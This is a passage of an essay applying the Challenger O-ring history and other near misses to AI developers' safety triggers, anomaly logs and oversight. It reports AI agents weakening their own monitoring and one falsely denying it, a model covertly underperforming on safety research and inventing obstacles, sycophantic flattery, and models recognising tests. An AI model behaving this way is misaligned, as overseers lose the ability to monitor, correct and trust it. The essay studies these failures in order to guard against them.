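1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a burnt ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that it may be dangerous.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When the shuttle came back safely, reviewers took its return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. At the next review, they compared any new damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original expectation of no damage.

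The Rogers Commission's report shows how NASA and Thiokol came to accept increasing O-ring damage on the shuttle. On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight on that basis, with a margin of about 5 percent. In January 1985, soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Then a nozzle ring from an April 1985 flight turned out to have lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed.

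Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a "launch constraint", which formally required the problem to be solved or explained away before the shuttle flew again. He then waived it for six flights in a row. A commissioner later suggested to him that he had accepted more damage as the damage got worse, and he agreed.

None of these decisions was obviously reckless when NASA made it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* relays Vaughan's point that the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. The check that the rings were seated probably made things worse. Technicians blew air into the joint, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure in the field joints. The air made holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through to the rings. Inspectors found field-joint damage on one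 of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen.

Past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. If every flight had carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have had a 29 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

Vaughan and the Rogers Commission disagree about blame. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice against launching in order to please a major customer. Vaughan calls the launch a disastrous mistake but rejects the charge of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, she recalls that mistakes in her own developing explanation led her to find errors in the documentary record, which made her account revisionist. If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would have achieved little, because NASA accepted the burnt rings through its normal procedures. But Marshall did not follow every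 procedure. NASA's rules required it to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and officials there did not know about the one concerning the rings.

### What the charts left out

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F. The table shows the record for field joints, the type that failed on that flight, by joint temperature.

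| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Damage to field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and soot past the primary ring in two joints; heat on a backup ring |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in one joint |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in one joint |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 63°F | Heat on one primary ring |
| 16 flights | 1981 to 1985 | 66°F to 81°F | None |
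| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion in one joint |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion in one joint |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Soot past the primary ring in two joints |
| STS-4 | June 1982 | 80°F | Unknown; boosters lost at sea |

Nobody had this table that night, when Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with NASA managers. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. A booster reaches full pressure in about 0.6 seconds. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

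The evidence was less one-sided than it looks now. According to Rogers Commission testimony, NASA's managers could cite two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. Someone also pointed out that 61-A had soot behind its rings after a launch at 75°F. The engineers had joint temperatures for only one other shuttle flight, 51-C, which had launched in the cold and also had soot. Boisjoly had inspected both and said that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker and more extensive. When the managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

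Adding the other damaged flights wouldn't have helped, since the seven range from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 250, excluding the flight whose boosters sank. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, but it is still strong. Statisticians who later modelled the record estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch, and at least 2 percent at 60°F. At those odds, the cost-loss rule clearly favoured waiting for a warmer day.

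Neither NASA nor Thiokol had kept a record of every flight, damaged or not, that someone could have consulted in an evening. That is a better criticism than the one in *Visual Explanations* (1997), where Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued that a single chart of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. His argument is unfair to the engineers, who didn't have the launch temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them the previous September and had not received them.

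The managers also reversed the burden of proof. In an ordinary review, Thiokol would have had to show that the shuttle was ready, but Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that a seal would fail when the design had survived 24 flights. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer for about half an hour, and one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, they recommended launching.

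### Near misses as successes

People may take more risk after a near miss, an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who learned of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who had not, because the situation felt safer to them.

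The same effect appears with hurricanes. Newswise describes a study in which members of the public and risk analysts decided whether to evacuate, and those who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to leave. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, call this complacency illegitimate because a person learns very little about the next storm from one lucky escape. They also found that people take more risk after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, but take more care if they see it as one that almost happened.

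Field evidence is less clear. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of evacuations in the two storms that found no sign of people ignoring the second warning because of the first. The experiments probably identify a real tendency, but they use individuals' hypothetical choices, so they can't show how strong that tendency is in an organisation with formal reviews.

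NASA's records are consistent with the experiments. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of the number of anomalies reported on each shuttle mission. Reports became less frequent before the Challenger accident and again before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The study's researchers thought staff had probably stopped reporting familiar problems rather than solved them. The falling count alone doesn't prove this, but there is direct testimony about the O-rings. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, told the Rogers Commission that the booster project had not logged erosion as an anomaly because it no longer considered erosion to be one.

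### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them in AI companies

AI developers may be drifting in the same way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are, based on four mechanisms it identifies in Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes. Its evidence is much better for some mechanisms than for others.

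Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto those who want to stop. The paper claims that this shift has already happened in AI, but the works it cites include a mathematical model of an AI race and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which give good reasons to expect such pressure but don't document an actual case like the January 27 meeting.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, developers may trust both the model and the tests more, and the next model may then face less resistance. The shuttle arithmetic applies here too, since a short run of releases without visible harm can occur even if each one carries a substantial risk.

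Structural secrecy is the tendency of divided work and layered reporting to keep information from people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything. On this subject, Barkett and colleagues rely on safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly criticised them, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. Their accounts are valuable because they are first-hand, but staff who stayed because they were satisfied had less reason to publish.

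The case is strongest for the last mechanism, eroded oversight. Developers largely write, test and enforce their own frontier safety frameworks, and outsiders struggle to match their expertise. But "erosion" may be the wrong word, because AI companies never had strong independent oversight to lose, and recent laws in Europe and California have added some.

The wider literature gives less support than Barkett and colleagues suggest. They cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it examined. But Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the empirical quality of the 33 papers they reviewed, because they described the literature as mostly conceptual. Most writers on the subject also start from an accident, so their cases are as biased a sample as the inquiries into surprise attacks.

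Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the companies' behaviour also fits honest learning under difficult conditions. An inspector can measure erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI developers also know far more about this kind of failure than NASA did in 1986, though that knowledge may not be enough to prevent it.

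They propose a useful test. If a company is learning, changes to its safety policy should follow new safety findings, and if it is normalizing deviance, they should follow competitors' moves. But in late 2026, safety findings and competitors' moves are both so frequent that almost any policy change will follow one of each within weeks. The test would work better if companies had to name the evidence behind each change when they made it.

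### OpenAI's disclosures in autumn 2026

OpenAI's disclosures are unusually good evidence for checking whether this is happening. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most from May or June. On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

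*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when framed as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI argues that the model should have openly refused many of these tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

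These anomalies are all ambiguous warnings. The disclosures match the first three steps of Vaughan's sequence: staff found a sign of danger, the company acknowledged it, and researchers reviewed it. Outsiders can't easily see whether the company has taken the fourth step, accepting the risk, because a developer can do that just by releasing the next model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol later in November and reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to catch sudden changes, but the same kind of comparison led NASA to accept more and more damage. If a future model had a gap of five percentage points on the safety research tasks, that would be an improvement on GPT-6 Astra's gap of six points, but still a serious defect compared with GPT-5.6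 Sol. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it has settled for the easier comparison, and OpenAI itself reported GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result.

The word "benign" needs similar care. It may turn out to be correct, but without a known cause, nobody can say whether the next occurrence will be benign too. And an agent that weakens its monitoring only out of persistence still makes it harder for people to notice an agent that does so for a worse reason.

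Regular disclosure of anomalies could either counter normalization or reinforce it. Four senior officials, including Challenger's launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had. Publishing anomalies makes such ignorance less likely and lets outside researchers compare cases that a company's own teams may have filed separately.

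However, NASA's managers had heard about O-ring erosion many times. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every earlier incident and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. People who are always told it is safe to continue learn to see the problem as routine. The near-miss experiments suggest that a monthly list of incidents in which "no harm resulted" could have the same effect, while reports that explain how close each incident came to causing harm could make readers more careful. There is little direct evidence on how people respond to a stream of AI incident reports. On balance disclosure seems worthwhile, mainly because without it the same few people would review the same anomalies in private. But it counters normalization only if someone is required to act when the anomalies continue.

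### Keeping an anomaly log

A developer could guard against drift with a procedure that costs little until an anomaly recurs:

1. Staff enter every anomaly in a dated log, including when it happened, when they noticed it, which model was involved and how many comparable runs showed nothing unusual. An entry stays open until someone has found the cause and verified a fix.
2. The log keeps the original standard beside every entry. If the developer later adopts a looser standard, it records the date and the evidence for the change, but goes on measuring new anomalies against the original as well.
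3. A set number of anomalies of one kind forces a review, as does any single anomaly worse than the predicted maximum. Neither a new model nor an attempted fix resets the count.
4. Each new model needs its own safety argument, based on evidence about that model. Earlier safe releases can support the argument but cannot replace it.
5. Someone outside the chain of command that wants the release reads the whole log, including the uneventful runs.

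Each rule addresses a specific failure at NASA. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close its O-ring problem reports while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who proposed this, told the Rogers Commission he did it "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, by mistake according to Mulloy. As a result, the launch constraint did not come up as an open item in the final reviews. The rule on outside readers addresses a separate failure, since the Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference.

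A rule requiring a review after three incidents would have applied to the field joints in April 1984, after flight 41-C and 21 months before the Challenger accident. It's easy to pick the right number in hindsight, and the reviewers might have approved the next flight anyway. But they would have had to judge the three incidents together, against a standard of no damage, without a launch planned for the next morning.

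For AI agents, the log needs the number of anomalies per task as well as the raw count, because a company whose agents run ten times as many tasks will see about ten times as many anomalies even if the agents are no worse. The log also needs entries from more than one source. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the covert underperformance, so a log fed only by those monitors would have looked reassuring.

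Nobody can treat every oddity as a crisis. Barkett and colleagues describe how operators at Three Mile Island handled routine anomalies informally for that reason, until their working habits no longer matched the written procedures. The log partly avoids this problem by separating recording from reviewing. An entry should take a few minutes to write, and most entries will lead to nothing further.

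An outside reader can look for drift in the wording of the entries as well as in the numbers. At NASA the standard changed from no damage to damage below a calculated maximum, and later reviews often accepted damage because it fell within past experience. Explanations also shrank. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the coldest flight was reduced to a one-page chart for the top-level review, without the warning about temperature. The chart justified the risk by citing the review for a flight ten months earlier and by relying on the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting as a reliable backup in 1982. In an AI developer's log, the equivalents would be a safety argument that mostly cites the previous model's, one that still includes a safeguard after tests have shown that models can evade it, or a type of anomaly that stops appearing in the log although no one has found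 its cause.

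## Writing the trigger before the evidence arrives

An anomaly log doesn't specify which entries require action. Mulloy had a point when he complained about the timing of Thiokol's new launch rule. The existing rules gave no minimum temperature for the joints, so the engineers had to argue for a rule and for applying it in the same telephone call.

### Standards chosen after the result

People who choose a standard after seeing the evidence can nearly always find a reason the evidence falls short of it. Suppose an AI model does well on a biology exam. A manager who wants to release it can reply that exams are easier than laboratory work. If the model then solves laboratory problems on paper, the manager can say that helping a novice do the physical work is different. If novices then do well with its help in a real laboratory, the manager can object that the trial was small or that the microbe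 was harmless.

Each objection is reasonable, and some may be correct, but there are many of them. If, for illustration, each of five objections had an independent 30 percent chance of persuading the group to dismiss a genuine warning, the group would accept the warning only 17 percent of the time. People who want to stop a release can change the standard just as freely, which gives the other side a reason to distrust them. Writing the trigger early means people have to raise their objections before they know which side the objections will help.

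Some AI safety advocates have proposed "retroactive if-then commitments". They argue that developers should act as though they had made such commitments years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might well have promised to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. The OpenAI agent that weakened its monitoring and then denied doing so would meet the literal wording of that promise. The advocates conclude that developers should pause, at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the developers have put them in place.

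The usual reply is that the early definitions were crude. In 2020, "deception" suggested a system that had its own plans and could carry them out. But the word also covers a model that misreports what it did on a coding task, or one that feigns agreement in a scenario researchers built to provoke it, and someone writing a rule in 2020 might not have wanted a pause for either. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who tries today to write the commitment they would have made in 2020 knows what models went on to do. Fischhoff's students could not set that kind of knowledge aside even when they tried.

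I think these replies defeat most versions of the proposal as a reason to pause, but "the definition was crude" is also an objection raised after the result, and people could raise it against any rule. The exercise is more useful when a developer applies it to its current rules. If a model did exactly what a rule describes, would staff agree that it had met the condition, or would they decide that the wording was crude? If they expect to find the wording crude, they should fix it now.

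If the wording is left for later, it may never be written. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic listed advanced cyberattack abilities as a possible serious danger but said the threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026, without ever setting the threshold (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy no longer ties any response to the results.

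### The Concept and the war of 1973

A trigger written early can also describe the wrong danger. By 1973 Israeli intelligence had an informal but widely accepted checklist, known as "the Concept", for when Egypt would go to war. Under it, Egypt would wait until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt. Israel also expected 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough to call up its reserves and move them to the border.

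The checklist made sense if Egypt followed its own doctrine, which came from the Soviet Union and required a war to begin with bombing the enemy's air force. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of Israeli military intelligence, therefore monitored Egyptian airfields and believed Egypt could not attack before the winter of 1973 at the earliest. But as Copple explains, Egypt had judged that Israel's air defences would destroy too many of its aircraft, so it planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. From late 1972 it bought anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles as well as fighters, which suited the new plan, though arms purchases are weak evidence of when a war will start.

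Egypt also supplied a harmless explanation for the troops that Israel could see. Its yearly Tahrir exercises simulated an invasion near the canal to get Israeli analysts used to a surge of forces there. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise. On October 4 it announced the release of 20,000 reservists. The call-up would have been a significant warning at any other time of year, but it looked like part of a normal exercise because it came in the usual season and was followed by a release.

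Israel's senior commanders did not realize until October 5, 1973, that Egypt's military buildup was not an exercise. By then, more infantry brigades and munitions were already heading for the Suez Canal. Israel ordered a partial call-up of reserves on the morning of October 6, the day Egypt attacked, although it had planned to do so at least two days before a war.

The Concept described one way Egypt might start a war, and analysts treated the absence of preparations for that kind of war as evidence of peace. Israel could have had a second trigger, such as a partial call-up of reservists whenever Egypt massed more than a set number of divisions near the canal, whatever the explanation. It would have fired in October 1973, but also during earlier exercises, and a yearly call-up might have cost more than Israel could afford. A cheaper response, such as reinforcing the canal line with regular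 troops, would have been easier to repeat.

After the war, an Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended making more room for dissent in intelligence analysis. Fifty years later, Israel had intelligence of a Hamas plan for a large attack from Gaza, known as Jericho Wall. Officials dismissed it as "aspirational" 14 months before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. They assumed that Hamas could not carry out the plan and that the likely Israeli response made it implausible. The plan was in effect an indicator list written by the attacker. Analysts could have turned its steps into triggers, starting with any rehearsal of them, without first settling whether Hamas could carry it out.

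AI developers could make the same mistake, because a list of dangerous capabilities reflects a theory of how harm will come about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most developers scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A developer could assign one team to describe how a model might cause a catastrophe without setting off any existing trigger. The equivalent task in 1973 was to work out how Egypt could attack without bombers, as the Egyptian general staff had already done.

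### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic wrote its biological threshold well before any of its models came near it, but still found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed it. Its 2023 policy promised stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could help people create dangerous weapons. Anthropic (2026) admits that its pre-set thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, in large part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

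In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was over the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the cost to the company was reasonable.

In this case, an ambiguous warning did lead to action. Anthropic had already defined the response and was able to carry it out, which probably mattered more than the precision of the threshold. The threshold did much less to persuade others. The company had hoped that crossing it would help convince other developers and governments to act, but now says its own uncertainty made the case weak. That was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026, when it also dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

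Other developers made similar decisions. OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and to GPT-5 the next month, though it said it had no definitive evidence that either model had reached that level. Bengio and colleagues describe these decisions among other precautionary ones made in 2025.

A "cannot rule out" trigger reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, because the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. But the trigger may never switch off, because once models know enough biology to pass every quick test, each new one will meet the condition. A developer can tolerate that for safeguards it intends to keep, but the trigger doesn't help it decide when a later model needs something stronger than ASL-3.

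### How early an alert has to come

An alert threshold is meant to leave time for the slow steps. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term for a test result which indicates that a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of testing. The right level depends on how fast models improve and how long people take to respond. If *D* is the score at which a model becomes dangerous, *g* the number of points that scores rise each month, and *i*, *s* and *r* the months needed for the gap between tests, a confirming study and the response, then the alert level is

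*A* = *D* − *g*(*i* + *s* + *r*)

In a hypothetical case, models become dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise 3 points a month, and the developer tests every two months. A laboratory study takes six months and preparing safeguards takes two. Together these delays last ten months, in which scores rise 30 points, so the alert has to come at 50. Preparing the safeguards during the study would allow it to come at 56. A developer that set the alert at 70 would have a little over three months before models became dangerous, which is too short to finish the study. The formula assumes steady progress, so a developer that expects sudden jumps needs a larger margin.

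Developers disagree about what the danger level is, and even about what kind of thing to measure. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds in three frameworks.

| Framework | Condition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | An estimate of harm with and without the AI |
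| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | A test of what the model can do |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A test of what the model can do |

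A model could meet OpenAI's "High" condition without meeting Google DeepMind's, since a capable model adds little harm if few attackers can use it. Anterola and colleagues propose translating both conditions into expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. In an invented example, 1,000 attacks a year with a 2 percent success rate and $5 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $100 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $300 million, of which the model accounts for $200 million.

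This gives outsiders a common unit, but people could dispute its three numbers after an alarm, so a developer would have to decide beforehand how to estimate them. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber values as illustrative, and for biology they found too little evidence to support any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they would measure the usual pace of AI progress and set the trigger at a clear departure from that pace.

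### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's rule for contacting the police is a trigger that concerns users rather than models. In 2025 the condition was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

According to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, then killed five students and a staff member at a school before killing herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company closed the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote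 to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

Lawsuits by victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the company's public relations and policy side overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denying that the executive named in the complaints took part or that public relations played any role. No court has ruled on the dispute yet. OpenAI lost its bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*), so outsiders may eventually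 be able to judge how strong the warning was.

The wording of the test made a report unlikely, whoever made the decision. The attack was eight months away, so it may not have been imminent in any ordinary sense. Reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still missed the danger. To call the attack imminent, they would have needed evidence equivalent to the Russian field hospitals, and a person planning violence has little reason to give a chatbot a date.

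*Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, describes a looser rule, under which the risk must still be imminent and credible but a user need not state the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. The letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". Global News asked repeatedly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI already had a rule that covered the account but had not rechecked the cases it had not reported under the old rule.

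There is a serious case for setting a high bar before companies report users to police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that low standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse" over private writing, and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same logic would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but would judge the company by its process and whether it followed that process. He wants governments to require companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make. If the standards prove too strict, he wants governments to set uniform requirements.

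OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure, no number of conversations reviewed and no count of arrests or charges. It linked to news of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The police held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. The report may have saved the child's life or put a harmless man in jail. Without the outcomes of all the reports, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new threshold for reporting is too low. The old threshold looks too high for at least some cases, mainly because it required an imminent threat. A better rule would keep a demanding test of credibility and drop the requirement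 that the attack be imminent.

### Unease that no metric captured

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said in its May 2 account that the new version had done well on standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test and trial results, and it decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

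The testers had noticed something real, but their remarks didn't count towards any condition for stopping. How much weight such remarks deserve in general is less clear, because OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If testers feel uneasy about every update, their unease doesn't help identify the bad ones. A developer could check how well testers' judgments predict problems by having them record a verdict before every release and comparing the verdicts with what happened.

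### Choosing a type of trigger

| Type of trigger | Example | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The model scores 50 or more on a fixed test | Outsiders can check it | The test may cover the wrong ability |
| Failure to rule out | Staff cannot make an accepted case for safety by a deadline | The burden of proof falls on release | Every later model may meet it |
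| Anomaly count | Three incidents of one kind | It picks up small, repeated signs | Staff may stop recording them |
| Loss of ability to measure | The model seems to recognise more than 5 percent of tests | It stops weak tests from reassuring people | A model may hide that it recognises a test |
| Expert judgement | Two of five named testers object in writing | It can cover dangers that nobody listed | Managers may put pressure on the testers |

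Losing the ability to measure a model's capabilities deserves more attention than it gets. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often exploit loopholes in tests and distinguish tests from real use. A developer with only a capability score could take the resulting low scores as good news. Anthropic's laboratory trial is another example, because a study that always finishes after the next model arrives provides little evidence about the newest one. In both cases the developer knows less than it did before, and it can write a trigger that makes this a reason for caution.

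No single type of trigger covers all the failures described above, so a developer will probably want several, any one of which is enough to set off the first response. Having several produces more false alarms, so this works only if the first response places little burden on the developer.

### A bad trigger and a better one

An invented bad trigger might read:

> If a model demonstrates severe biological capabilities that pose a credible and imminent risk, the company may consider pausing deployment or taking other measures as appropriate.

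"Demonstrates" puts the burden of proof on whoever raises the alarm. "Severe" has no measure attached, and "imminent" rules out an early response. The last clause would let the company do nothing and still comply. Real frameworks contain a lot of this language. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and that all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which may encourage vagueness because vague promises are harder to break.

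A better version, with invented numbers, could read:

> The biology team runs version 4 of the laboratory test on each model before release and every two months afterwards. The trigger fires if any of the following is true:
>
> (a) The model scores 50 or more out of 100.
>
> (b) Thirty days after the first test, fewer than two of the three outside reviewers have accepted a written case that the model would raise a novice's success rate on the agreed harmless practice task by less than half.
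>
> (c) The model shows signs of recognising the test in more than 5 percent of transcripts.
>
> (d) At least two of the five named testers object to release in writing.
>
> The release hold starts the same day. Objections to the design of the test can change version 5, but not this result.

Condition (a) uses the alert level calculated earlier. Condition (b) would probably have fired for Claude Opus 4. Condition (d) gives testers the standing they lacked at OpenAI. The final sentence allows all reasonable objections to a biology test, but they apply only to the next version.

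The draft still has weak points. Reviewers who dislike AI could refuse every case under (b), and a company could choose reviewers who never refuse. The numbers are arbitrary, although 50 is no more arbitrary than a speed limit. The draft also covers only biology, so it needs the team that looks for unlisted routes to harm.

### Changing a trigger

Developers have to be able to revise their triggers, because some will be wrong. The danger is that they will do it when a particular model is about to fail. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a correction from a retreat. A change rule could have five parts:

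1. The triggers in force when staff first test any version of a model apply to that model until its release, and to later versions built from it.
2. A stricter trigger takes effect at once. A looser one applies only to new models whose testing starts at least 90 days after the developer publishes the change.
3. The developer publishes the old wording, the new wording, the evidence for the change and the name of any model that had come close to the old threshold.
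4. When a trigger becomes stricter, staff review the past year's cases that the old wording let through.
5. If a test turns out to be faulty, staff may repair it and run it again, but any hold stays in place until the new result is in.

The first two parts prevent a developer from loosening a threshold for a model already under test. NASA in effect loosened its own threshold each time it accepted more O-ring damage so that the shuttle could fly. The fourth part addresses the gap at Tumbler Ridge, where reviewing closed cases under the new criteria would have brought up the June 2025 account.

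This rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model because of a threshold that everyone now agrees is too strict. But that affects only the model and its direct successors, while a threshold that a developer can loosen mid-test won't constrain the developer when it matters. A more troubling objection is that developers who know they can't loosen a trigger later will write a loose one to begin with. Publishing the triggers helps a little, because rivals and regulators can compare them. A common minimum of the kind Anterola and colleagues propose would help more.

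The exception for faulty tests is the easiest part to abuse. Almost any test has some fault, and a manager facing a delay will be motivated to find it. The person who decides whether a test is faulty should therefore not be someone who wants the model released.

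## Giving a named person the duty and the authority to act

A trigger can fire and still change nothing if nobody has the job of responding to it. Inquiries describe three faults of this kind. When several people could act, each may feel less need to, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The facts may also be split between people who don't talk to one another, so nobody sees the whole danger. Or someone may see the danger clearly but lack the authority to act. Naming a responsible person deals with diffusion, but it does little good if that person never receives the reports or cannot give an order.

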